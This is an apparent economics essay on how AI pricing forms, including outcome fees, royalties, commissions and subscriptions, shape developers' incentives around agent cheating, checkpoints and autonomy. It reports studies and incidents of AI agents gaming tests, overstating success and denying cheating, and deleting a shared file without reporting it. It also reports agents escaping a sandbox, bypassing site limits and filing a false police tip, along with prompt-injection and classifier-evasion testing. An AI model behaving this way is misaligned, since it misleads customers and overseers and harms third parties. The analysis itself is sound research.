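| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. A contract that paid for freeing up space would have paid for this run.

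When an agent tampers with a check, the customer pays for work that wasn't done. Suppose a developer charges $5 for each coding task that passes its tests. Out of 1,000 tasks, the agent completes 800 and passes the tests on another 41, or 4.1%, by cheating. The customer pays $4,205 for work that should have cost $4,000. If the agent cheated on only eight tasks, the overcharge would be $40. Reducing the cheating this much would lose the developer $165 of revenue, unless it turned some of those failures into real successes or kept customers who would otherwise have left.

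Gray Swan's rates probably overstate how often this would happen in practice, because the company wrote the scenarios to detect cheating. The estimates are also imprecise enough that small differences between models may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but says it pays for the public ones itself.

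A related problem, agents overstating their success, appears at lower rates in real work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used a language model to look for this behaviour and found severe cases in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public dataset and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions at Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works. Cases counted as severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one that it couldn't convert. A customer who relied on the agent's report would have paid in full for an incomplete job.

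Telling agents how they will be judged may encourage cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round. Outcome contracts for code use a similar rule, though no money changed hands in the experiments. Cheating also spread, with 94% of agents cheating after they saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

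None of these studies shows that outcome pricing makes models cheat. The agents learned to cheat in training, regardless of how their developers charged for them. Pricing affects how much a developer gains by removing the behaviour, but developers also have strong reasons to remove it that don't depend on pricing. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

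### Refunds, delays and penalties

Refunds reduce the gain from false success but rarely eliminate it. Suppose the fee is P and the customer discovers a false success with probability q. With a refund and no other penalty, the seller earns (1 − q)P on average, which is more than the zero it would earn by admitting failure. If the seller must also pay a penalty D, its average gain is

(1 − q)P − qD

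This is zero when D = P(1 − q)/q. The table shows the penalty for a fee of 99 cents.

| Share of false successes discovered | Penalty needed on top of the refund |
|---|---|
| 10% | $8.91 |
| 25% | $2.97 |
| 50% | $0.99 |
| 90% | $0.11 |

Fin's rules provide for the refund but no penalty, so Intercom never earns less from a false resolution than from an honest failure, apart from the effect on its reputation.

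Delaying payment gives mistakes more time to appear, which raises q. At 10% annual interest, waiting 30 days for 99 cents costs the seller only about 0.8 cents. A clawback, which lets the customer recover money it has already paid, also allows time for mistakes to appear, but it depends on the seller being able and willing to return the money. Both become less useful as time passes, because it gets harder to tell whether the agent or something else caused a problem.

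The customer can also catch more false successes by auditing resolutions. If each audit costs 50 cents and the customer audits one resolution in ten, auditing costs an average of 5 cents per resolution. A penalty of $8.91 is then enough, provided the audits catch every false success. But if audits wrongly fail 5% of genuine successes, an honest seller loses about 5 cents per resolution in refunds and penalties, and would probably raise its price to compensate.

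An agent can't be relied on to check its own work. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested models' cyber skills and looked for cheating, which it defines as going outside a task's scope or breaking an explicit rule. GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, most would not admit it. AISI used another language model to find the cheating and describes its figures as lower bounds because that monitor may have missed some cases. An outside checker is therefore more reliable than the agent's own account, but it can still miss cheating.

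A customer can make cheating easier to catch by hiding some of the tests or by planting opportunities to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds shortcuts to a well-known set of coding tasks. Taking a shortcut leaves a trace that software can detect, so no person or model has to judge whether the AI cheated. A customer could mix a few such tasks into ordinary work and use the results to decide how much of the rest to audit.

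Rejecting bad work may not be enough to change the agents' behaviour. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, and most copied a cheat labelled "rejected". Withholding the fee gives the developer a reason to fix this problem, but the developer still has to work out how, for example by removing rejected work from the records other agents can read.

For serious harm, the penalty has to depend on the damage instead of the fee. If one conversation in 10,000 causes a loss of $500, the average loss is 5 cents per conversation. Refunding the 99-cent fee would cost the seller about a hundredth of a cent per conversation, which is almost no incentive. A seller that had to cover the full loss would spend up to 5 cents per conversation to prevent it. The drawback is that large penalties also make difficult customers less attractive, so they could make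 sellers even more selective. (A later section covers warranties and liability.)

### Paying for quality that is hard to measure

A customer often can't tell how much effort a developer has put into an answer. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite a decline in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two design changes. The model began setting its own thinking time, and the default effort level became medium. In Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen's interpretation, the changes increased the provider's profit. They also made answers faster, so profit may not have been the motive. But under an outcome contract, completing fewer tasks would have reduced Anthropic's revenue.

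The researchers' proposed remedy is to pay according to statistical evidence of quality. Suppose a developer can answer with a cheap model or with a strong one that costs 4 cents more, and the customer sees only the answer. The strong model passes a quality test 80% of the time and the cheap one 60%. A bonus B for passing makes the strong model worthwhile if it earns the developer at least the extra cost:

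B × (0.80 − 0.60) ≥ 4 cents

The bonus must be at least 20 cents, and the customer pays 16 cents on average. With a sharper test, which the strong model passes 90% of the time and the cheap one 40%, a bonus of 8 cents is enough and the average payment falls to 7.2 cents. The sharper test therefore saves the customer money if it costs less than 8.8 cents per answer.

An adaptive contract saves money by using an expensive test only when a cheap one suggests that the expensive test will be informative. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment by Saig and colleagues in which a provider secretly chooses between GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The customer wants GPT-4o, the best of the three. The customer first checks the answer's length, which is free, and can then pay for an evaluation that compares the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, another advanced model.

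The best contract in the experiment paid 3 cents for any answer of at least 250 tokens, with no further checks. Shorter answers were evaluated, and the contract paid 47 cents for those that compared well. The customer's expected benefit was 14% higher than under the best simpler contract, which paid for length alone.

This contract would be easy to exploit if the provider could do more than choose a model. The provider could prompt GPT-3.5 to write at least 250 tokens and collect 3 cents every time, the same padding problem that affects per-token pricing. The experiment also measured the quality of the answers, not their safety. For an agent, a better first signal might be whether it deleted a test or changed files outside its task. The customer could then pay for the expensive review only when the agent had done one of these things.

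## Royalties, commissions and equity-style deals

Under a revenue share, a developer earns more when its customer's product sells well, possibly years after the model was used to help make it, so the developer has a reason to want the product to last. But a product can keep selling while it hurts people who never bought it. A developer that gets part of the revenue but bears none of that harm can gain by taking risks with other people's safety.

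### OpenAI's royalty proposal

Friar's January 2026 post on licensing and intellectual property did not explain how such deals would work, but she was more specific on OpenAI's podcast. If a customer used OpenAI's technology to find a successful drug, OpenAI would get "a licensed portion of all its sales", according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's finance chief just dropped some hints*. She called this "great alignment for us with our customer". At the World Economic Forum in Davos, she suggested that OpenAI could take a "license to the drug that is discovered", which The Information interpreted as a share of the profits. Unlike a share of profits, a share of sales would pay OpenAI even if the drug lost money.

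Some of the public reaction was hostile. One commenter in the Hacker News thread *OpenAI to Take a Percentage from Customer AI-Assisted R&D Outcomes* compared OpenAI to a book publisher claiming part of a reader's income. A newspaper commentary was headlined *A finder's fee for success you found yourself*. Neither shows what drug companies thought of the idea.

Kevin Weil of OpenAI then clarified that Friar had meant partnerships that large organisations had expressed interest in, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*. Weil said OpenAI was not making such deals, and that any future one would be a bespoke agreement with a company and would not affect individual users.

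On February 3, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said OpenAI might cover a drug company's model costs and "get some royalty" on its discoveries. He confirmed that OpenAI had no such partnerships, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have announced one since.

### Royalties and milestones in drug discovery

Payment by success is already common in AI drug discovery. Contracts often combine royalties with milestones, which are fixed payments due when a drug reaches a stage such as its first human trial. In January 2024, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced a deal with the drugmaker Eli Lilly. Isomorphic would receive $45 million upfront, up to $1.7 billion in milestones, and royalties on any sales. Only the upfront payment was guaranteed, and it made up less than 3%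 of the maximum Isomorphic could receive before royalties.

A milestone payment for starting a trial rewards a technology company for getting a drug into the trial quickly, and the company usually keeps the money even if the drug later harms patients. A royalty ends if regulators take the drug off the market, so it gives the company more reason to care about side effects that appear late.

But royalties take a long time to arrive. When OpenAI announced its purchase of the drug-development platform Orchestra Bio in October 2026, it put the average time from choosing a biological target to American approval at roughly 10 to 15 years. Suppose OpenAI gave a partner $2 million worth of computing in return for a 5% royalty on a drug with a 10% chance of success. If the royalties arrived 15 years later on average and OpenAI discounted future income at 10% a year, a successful drug would need about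 $1.7 billion in lifetime sales for OpenAI to break even.

Drug companies may also refuse to give up a royalty. In *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, Albergotti (2026) argues that clinical trials are the main obstacle to new medicines. AI-designed drugs generally do better in the first phase of trials, which tests safety, but they are no more likely to win approval. Albergotti compares OpenAI's idea to offering Stephen King free word-processing software for a share of his next book's royalties. If trials are the main obstacle, a drug's sales are probably also a noisy measure of the developer's work, because they depend so much on biology and on how well the drug company runs its trials.

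Chai Discovery, a startup that OpenAI has invested in, sells access to its models and develops no drugs of its own. By October 2026 it had signed six pharmaceutical partners in nine months, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI孵化的AI制药独角兽*. One of them, GSK, first chose some targets, had Chai's model design proteins for them, and tested the designs in its own laboratories. A customer that can check quality this way has less need to tie payment to a drug's eventual success. The same article says the industry long believed the large profits came from owning part of the drugs, which Chai's co-founder Joshua Meier disputes.

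Anthropic has gone further than taking a royalty. In October it bought Mithril Medicine, a one-employee company developing treatments for two rare forms of muscular dystrophy, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Buys One-Person Biotech to Prove Claude Can Make Drugs* (2026). As owner, Anthropic stands to gain all the profit if a treatment succeeds, and it bears the development costs if none does.

### A share of the gains without a share of the harm

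Suppose a product built with a developer's model has a 10% chance of $1 billion in sales and a 2% chance of causing $2 billion in harm to third parties. Extra screening would lower these chances to 9% and 1%. Expected sales would fall by $10 million, from $100 million to $90 million, and expected harm would fall by $20 million, from $40 million to $20 million.

A developer with a 5% royalty and no liability would lose $0.5 million by screening. If it also had to pay for 5% of the harm, it would save $1 million in expected damages and come out $0.5 million ahead. In general, a developer with a share s of the sales and a share h of the harm gains from screening if

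h × (harm avoided) > s × (sales lost)

Here, h must be more than half of s. The table shows how the terms of a deal change the developer's incentive, counting sales as profit for simplicity.

| The developer's deal | Effect of screening on its expected income |
|---|---|
| Fixed fee, no liability | None |
| 5% royalty, no liability | −$0.5 million |
| 5% royalty, pays 2.5% of the harm | None |
| 5% royalty, pays 5% of the harm | +$0.5 million |
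| 20% royalty, pays 5% of the harm | −$1 million |
| 5% stake in a customer firm that pays for all the harm | +$0.5 million |
| 5% stake in a customer firm that can pay only $500 million | −$0.25 million |

The last two rows show how an equity stake differs from a royalty. When the customer firm pays damages, its shares lose value, so a shareholder bears part of the cost even if nobody sues the shareholder. Damages don't reduce a royalty on sales unless the customer also sells less. But shareholders can't lose more than their stake. If the firm has only $500 million, it can't pay for most of a $2 billion disaster, and screening saves it just $5 million in expected damages. The firm and its shareholders would be better off without screening.

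A developer that bears the same percentage of the harm as it receives of the sales may still do too little. Suppose the screening costs $1 million and the developer has to pay all of it. With 5% of the sales and 5% of the harm, its share of the benefit would be $0.5 million, so it would lose $0.5 million by screening, even though the screening would be worth $9 million overall after its cost. The two firms could fix this by splitting the cost of screening in the same proportions as the sales.

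### When a long-lived stake favours safety

Unlike in the screening example, harm often reduces sales, and then a royalty can reward safety. Suppose a drug would earn $500 million a year for ten years, and the AI developer gets 5%. A flaw that forced the drug off the market after three years would cost the developer $175 million in royalties, so lowering the chance of such a flaw by one percentage point would be worth $1.75 million to it. A developer paid only for the tokens used to design the drug would lose nothing when the drug was withdrawn, apart from any damage to its reputation.

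Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a revenue share in which a safer product earns more. The developer first makes its model safer, and a customer firm then adds safety work of its own. If the developer receives a share δ of the revenue, their investments are

developer's safety = δr / (2c₀)

customer firm's added safety = (1 − δ)r / (2c₁)

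Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ describe how steeply costs rise for the developer and the customer firm, respectively. A larger revenue share for the developer leads it to do more safety work and the customer firm to do less. If the two have the same costs, these changes cancel out. But if safety work costs the developer half as much (c₀ = 0.5, with c₁ and r both 1), raising its share from 5% to 50% increases total safety from 0.525 to 0.75. The developer could well have lower costs in practice, since it can do some safety work once for many customers.

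In the model, a revenue share can also cause regulation to reduce safety. Suppose the developer and the customer firm have the same costs (c₀, c₁ and r are all 1) and split the revenue equally. Without regulation, total safety is 0.5, and each side contributes half. If the law requires only the customer firm to reach a minimum of 0.38, the developer stops its safety work because the customer firm has to meet the minimum anyway, and total safety falls to 0.38. With a 5% share for the developer, only a minimum between about 0.49 and 0.5 would reduce safety, and the reduction would be tiny. Tsoy, whose model adds competition between customer firms and uses different safety costs, finds no such effect.

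Laufer and colleagues assume that every improvement in safety brings in revenue. Their results therefore support revenue shares for products whose buyers notice and punish failures. The results don't apply to hazards that fall entirely on third parties, such as the risk that a drug-design tool also helps someone make a poison.

A long-term stake can also give a developer a reason to learn how customers use its model. In December 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it was taking a stake in Thrive Holdings, a company that buys and builds businesses. OpenAI said it would place research, product and engineering teams inside Thrive's companies, starting with accounting and IT services. Citing the Financial Times, Çıtak (2025) reports in *OpenAI is trading services for a stake in Thrive Holdings* that OpenAI paid no cash and would supply staff, models and services in exchange.

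An engineer who works alongside accountants might notice that an agent keeps recording invoices in the wrong tax year. OpenAI would never learn that from token counts. Thrive's founder, Joshua Kushner, also said the businesses have real-world data that can help improve models. But the announcement emphasises speed, accuracy and lower costs, and OpenAI could learn a lot about those without looking for harm to outsiders.

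### Commissions on purchases

A developer can also earn a commission when its chatbot helps sell something. OpenAI tried this with Instant Checkout, a feature launched in September 2025 that let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT. Merchants paid OpenAI a fee on each completed purchase. For shops on the e-commerce platform Shopify, the fee was 4% from late January 2026, according to *OpenAI to charge 4% fee on Shopify ChatGPT checkout* (Lagonsin, 2026).

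Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* reports that OpenAI removed the feature on March 4. The 4% fee had lasted little more than a month. Purchases moved to retailers' own apps and websites, according to The Keyword's *OpenAI drops plan for direct checkout inside ChatGPT*.

While Instant Checkout existed, OpenAI said that the fee did not influence ChatGPT's product results. But OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) also says that when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT considered "whether Instant Checkout is enabled" in ranking them, along with price, quality and availability. If two shops sold the same $800 sofa and only one had enabled the feature, OpenAI would earn $32 from a sale by that shop and nothing from a sale by the other. OpenAI said it did this to give users a better experience, and buying inside the chat probably was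 more convenient. To find out whether the fee also played a part, researchers would need to see whether rankings changed when OpenAI changed the fee but not the checkout process.

Commissions have distorted the advice of human salespeople. In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) sent trained shoppers to life insurance agents in India. The agents overwhelmingly recommended unsuitable policies that paid high commissions. When a new rule forced agents to disclose their commission on one product, they tended to recommend other products that paid high commissions and did not require disclosure.

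ChatGPT itself earns no commission, so OpenAI would have to build this kind of bias into its model or ranking software, deliberately or by training on sales. That would affect millions of shoppers at once, but it might leave records an auditor could inspect.

A commission can also give an agent too little reason to find a better deal. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) examined nearly 100,000 home sales in the Chicago area. Estate agents sold their own homes for 3.7% more than comparable homes they sold for clients, and left them on the market 9.5 days longer. On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is $11,100, but an agent who keeps 1.5% of the price would earn about $170 of that. A developer who earns a 4% commission on what a shopping assistant's users buy has an even worse incentive, because finding the $800 sofa for $700 would save the shopper $100 but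 reduce the developer's commission by $4.

Refunds correct some of this. OpenAI refunded the merchant's fee if the shopper returned the product, according to eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT*. This gave OpenAI a reason to avoid recommending sofas that people would send back. But shoppers won't return a sofa over its price if they never learn that another shop had the same one for less.

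Steering is harder to notice when an agent makes the purchase itself. In November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents, called Dots, buy things with a user's card. Owen (2026), citing a CNBC report in *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue*, writes that OpenAI is not initially taking a cut. Immerman and Rodriguez (2026), in *Who Gets Paid When AI Does the Shopping?*, imagine an assistant that knows a user's budget and diet, picks a restaurant and has dinner delivered. The user never browses a marketplace or sees a sponsored listing. If OpenAI later charged restaurants a commission, it would need another way to tell the user which ones had paid.

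Shops can also limit an agent's choices. Immerman and Rodriguez note that Amazon banned Meta's Muse agent in September 2026, while Shopify welcomed it. OpenAI has another conflict of interest. Forrester reports that Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in the company in February, so an OpenAI agent may have to choose between one of the company's largest investors and a rival shop. There is no public evidence that this has affected its recommendations.

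### Favouring partners

An equity stake can give a developer a reason to relax its rules for one customer. Suppose a biotechnology company worth $2 billion buys $1 million of tokens a year from a developer that owns 5% of it. If a safety restriction slowed the company's research enough to lower its value by 2%, the developer's stake would lose $2 million, twice what the developer earns from the company's tokens in a year. The developer would gain by exempting the company from its biology filters, or by being slow to investigate suspicious use of the account.

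Some exemptions are reasonable. A laboratory that the developer knows well may pose less risk than an anonymous account, and owning a stake in the laboratory can make it easier for the developer to check how it works. But the people who judge the risk may also benefit from the exemption. Developers could leave the decision to a safety team with no financial interest in the investment, and apply the same test to companies they don't own. They could also publish their stakes. The Indian insurance study suggests publishing all of them, because partial disclosure can shift a conflict of interest to the deals that remain secret.

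A developer that owns products can also end up competing with its customers. *Novo looks to Anthropic's AI models to 'supercharge' drug development* (Jensen, 2026) reports that the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk will use Claude Science, Anthropic's product for researchers. Anthropic now has drug programmes of its own. Mithril works on rare muscle diseases, which are far from Novo's main business of diabetes and obesity. If their work came to overlap, Novo might worry that Anthropic would learn from its research or keep the best tools for itself. Novo could then demand zero data retention, which would make misuse harder to detect.

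## How payment affects the autonomy given to agents

A seller that charges by the result has a direct reason to remove checkpoints where an agent waits for a person, because some tasks then never finish and the seller isn't paid for them. But the lost revenue is small compared with the value of the time customers save when an agent doesn't stop. The published evidence suggests that better models and customers' dislike of interruptions have increased autonomy more than payment has.

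### The settings a developer chooses

A developer decides which actions an agent needs permission for and which setting new users start with. Claude Code originally asked for permission before running any command or changing any file. Users who tired of the prompts could run it in a sandbox, a sealed-off area where an agent can do little damage, or turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a sandbox is safe but takes a lot of upkeep, while turning off the prompts is unsafe in most situations.

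Auto mode is a compromise in which a classifier, software that judges whether an action is risky, checks each action before it runs. The classifier blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and Claude then usually finds another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude goes back to asking for approval. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team subscription plans on August 14, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans, so it now also affects people who use Claude for work other than coding.

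OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has comparable settings called Auto-review and Full Access. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test both companies' agents by hiding malicious instructions in material the agents read. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19% of the time in Full Access and 5.8% of the time in Auto-review, so the setting greatly affected the model's safety. None succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude with the prompts turned off, so most of Claude's advantage came from the model. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

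### One checkpoint under four forms of payment

Suppose the furniture shop has an agent place orders with suppliers. In 1% of tasks, the agent makes an error that costs the shop $500, such as ordering the wrong fabric. If the manager had to approve each order, she would catch these errors and save the shop an average of $5 per task. Her time to read each order would cost $2. She would also answer some requests too late, so 5% of tasks would never finish. If a completed order earns the shop $20, those lost orders would cost another $1 per task. The shop would therefore be $2 per task better off requiring her approval.

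The table shows how the checkpoint affects the seller's income if each task uses tokens that sell for 60 cents and cost 30 cents to produce, and half of those tokens are used after the checkpoint.

| Payment form | What changes for the seller | Effect per task |
|---|---|---|
| Per-token pricing | Loses the profit on tokens that unfinished tasks would have used | −0.8 cents |
| Subscription | Saves the computing cost of those tokens | +0.8 cents |
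| Outcome-based pricing, $0.99 per completed order | Loses fees on unfinished tasks, but earns fees on tasks that errors would have spoiled | −3.2 cents |
| Revenue share, 5% of sales | Loses its share of the unfinished orders | −4.3 cents |
| Revenue share, 5% of profit | Gains 5% of the shop's $2 | +10.8 cents |

Adding a checkpoint loses the seller that charges 99 cents per order about 5 cents in fees from unfinished tasks. If the seller loses only its fee when an order goes wrong, catching the errors saves it about 1 cent. It also saves a little on computing, but the checkpoint still leaves it about 3 cents worse off, even though the checkpoint is worth $2 to the shop.

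The shop could remove this incentive by agreeing to pay the 99 cents even when the manager lets an order lapse, which would cost it about 5 cents per task. But the seller could then earn a fee by stopping to ask whenever it expected to fail.

The subscription seller gains slightly from the checkpoint, unless it annoys subscribers into cancelling. A manager who handles 20 orders a month would see no error in about four months out of five, and in those months the checkpoint would seem to waste $40 of her time. In the earlier example of a $20 subscription that costs $8 a month to serve, a rise in monthly cancellations from 5% to 5.1% would erase the seller's saving.

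A share of sales and a share of profit give opposite results because the wrong fabric reduces the shop's profit without necessarily reducing its sales. Most sellers would find it hard to get a share of profit, since they would need to see the customer's accounts.

### Who bears the loss and who sets the checkpoint

If the outcome-based seller had to cover the $500 loss, it would add the checkpoint, because doing so would save it $5 per task. It would add one even if it had to cover just $3.21 of each loss, which is less than 1%. But full responsibility could lead to too many checkpoints, because the seller doesn't pay for the manager's time. The seller would interrupt her to prevent a $50 error, which saves it 50 cents per task on average, although the interruption costs the shop $3. The shop would want the checkpoint only for errors that cost more than $300.

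When the shop controls the setting, it weighs all of these costs and keeps the checkpoint under any form of payment. The seller can still influence the choice through the default, and a shop that has never had a $500 error may underestimate how often such errors happen. The manager who finds the prompts tedious may also not be the person who has to pay for mistakes out of their budget.

The answer is different when a third party bears the loss. Suppose the error exposes a stranger's bank details, and the stranger loses $500. The checkpoint now costs the shop $3 per task and saves it nothing, so the shop will want to turn it off. The seller with a 5% share of profit, whose interests matched the shop's before, now loses about 14 cents by adding it. The stranger would gain $5 on average from the checkpoint but has no say in whether it is used. None of the four payment forms fixes this, but making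 the shop or the seller pay for the harm would.

### Checking only the last step

A customer can also save time by letting the agent complete several steps between checkpoints. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a firm whose work consists of steps in a fixed order. A worker can do a step by hand, or give it to AI and check the result. The firm can also give AI a chain of adjacent steps and have the worker check only the last one. If the chain fails, the AI repeats it until it succeeds. On average, this takes the worker

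t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Here t is the time needed to instruct the AI and check the last step once, and each q is the AI's chance of getting one of the n steps right.

Their numerical example has three steps, with times in arbitrary units.

| Step | Time by hand | Worker's time per AI attempt | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

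If the firm considered each step separately, the worker would do steps 1 and 2 by hand and give step 3 to AI, which would take 35.4 units of the worker's time. Having AI do all three in a chain takes only 15.6. The chain succeeds in just 26% of attempts, so it takes about four attempts on average, but each one uses only 4 units of the worker's time. The firm therefore gives AI a step that AI gets wrong 70% of the time.

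In this model, the only consequence of a failed attempt is having to try again. That is reasonable for a draft that nobody has sent, but an agent that can delete files or submit forms may do damage before the worker sees the result. In the example, the chain saves about 20 units of time per finished job compared with the step-by-step arrangement, but causes about 2.8 more failures. It stops being worthwhile if each failure does damage equivalent to more than about 7 units of time. If outsiders suffer that damage, the firm has no financial reason to stop using the chain.

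Demirer and colleagues assume that running the AI again is free, as it is for a subscriber within a quota. Per-token pricing could discourage long chains, but the effect is probably small. If a unit is one minute of work at $60 an hour, the tokens for each step would have to cost about $1.90 for the chain to cost more than the step-by-step arrangement. The hour-long coding session described earlier used only 62.5 cents' worth of tokens, although agents' token use varies widely.

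Better models can have a much larger effect. If the firm were choosing only whether to chain steps 2 and 3, the worker would do step 2 by hand until the AI's success rate on it reached about 43%. Chaining the steps would then become cheaper, and nobody would check step 2 on its own. A small improvement in a model can therefore lead a firm to drop a checkpoint even if prices stay the same.

Demirer and colleagues also looked for chains in real work, using Anthropic's data on which tasks people give to Claude. Steps done by AI were next to each other much more often than would be expected by chance. This supports their account of how customers organise work, but they didn't test whether pricing affects that organisation.

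### How closely people check

In the example, the shop's manager catches every error, but people who approve many requests become careless. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, though that alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless. Users examine larger decisions more closely, and reject 39% of the plans that Claude asks them to approve.

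Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Engineers at work might be more careful because they have more to lose than the testers, who were not working on their own code.

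A manager who caught 13.6% of the agent's errors would save the shop 68 cents per task, but her review would cost $3. She would have to catch at least 60% to make the checkpoint worthwhile. An automated check that caught 89% would save $4.45 without taking any of her time. Having her review everything as well would add very little. In the experiment, the testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% of all dangerous commands.

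Frequent prompts can also lead people to stop checking. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts turned off, and 62% of users have either done this at some point or told the agent to stop asking about certain commands. Without auto mode, these users might have no check at all.

Anthropic's evidence from real work is less convincing than its experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own settings, and the systems may flag the two kinds of session for different reasons. If they flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the percentage for auto mode would be lower even if it prevented no harm. The figures are also rates per flagged session, so total harm could still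 rise if auto mode led people to give agents much more work.

Auto mode can also fail, because its classifier misses some dangerous actions. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with dangerous actions designed to get past it, and it missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, it still missed 7%. Anthropic recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes themselves.

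### Which customers got more autonomy first

Anthropic made auto mode the default on subscription plans but left it optional for Enterprise and API customers, who pay for usage. If per-token revenue were driving its decisions about autonomy, Anthropic would have had a reason to start with the customers it bills for tokens, because agents that run for longer use more of them. The company said it wanted to give administrators time to review the change, which is a plausible reason.

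This is only weak evidence that payment doesn't influence autonomy. Subscribers who leave agents running may use up their quotas and move to a more expensive plan. Anthropic also planned to make auto mode the default for Enterprise and API customers within about a month, so it intended only to delay giving them more autonomy. However, its October update shows that Enterprise customers were still waiting.

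The charge for the classifier is a clearer example of how payment can affect safety. The classifier uses a few extra tokens for each action, and Anthropic initially charged for them, so a customer could save money by turning off the prompts and doing without the classifier. In August, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for these tokens and said it would do the same for its other customers. This removes the customer's financial reason to avoid the check, but Anthropic now bears the cost and so has a reason to make the classifier cheaper.

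### Unintended actions on real websites

Agents can also take harmful actions when no customer is paying for the task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of incident. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required payment or an access code. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

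Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. But a false tip could waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, and neither the police nor that person had agreed to the test.

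Because these incidents happened in tests and internal work, the way customers pay can't have caused them directly. They probably resulted from training. After more serious incidents earlier in the year, Anthropic found that Claude had tended to misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and had been willing to take harmful actions when focused narrowly on completing a task. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports that Anthropic considers its alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended, still inadequate for skills such as searching and using a computer. Commercial pressure to release these skills quickly might have contributed, but there is no direct evidence of this.

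*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations. This made some tests less realistic but didn't directly reduce sales. Doing the same for customers' agents would have been much more expensive. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its main subscription plans.

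These decisions may be consistent. Auto mode is meant to block actions aimed outside the user's environment, so it might have stopped the false tip. A user is also more likely than a company running thousands of automated tests to notice a strange action. But one would also expect these decisions from a developer that finds it easier to restrict an agent when no customer is paying for its work.

### Payment compared with other causes

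An Anthropic study reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users were gradually letting Claude Code do more work without approval, even before Anthropic changed the default of approving each action manually. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the longest sessions had become much longer, with top users letting the agent work for more than 40 minutes. Experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more often when something looked wrong, so they still supervised the agent, but in a different way.

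The study also concluded that people gave agents less freedom than the models could handle. Autonomy could therefore keep rising as users gain experience, even if models and prices stay the same. Better models add to this by making longer runs more likely to succeed.

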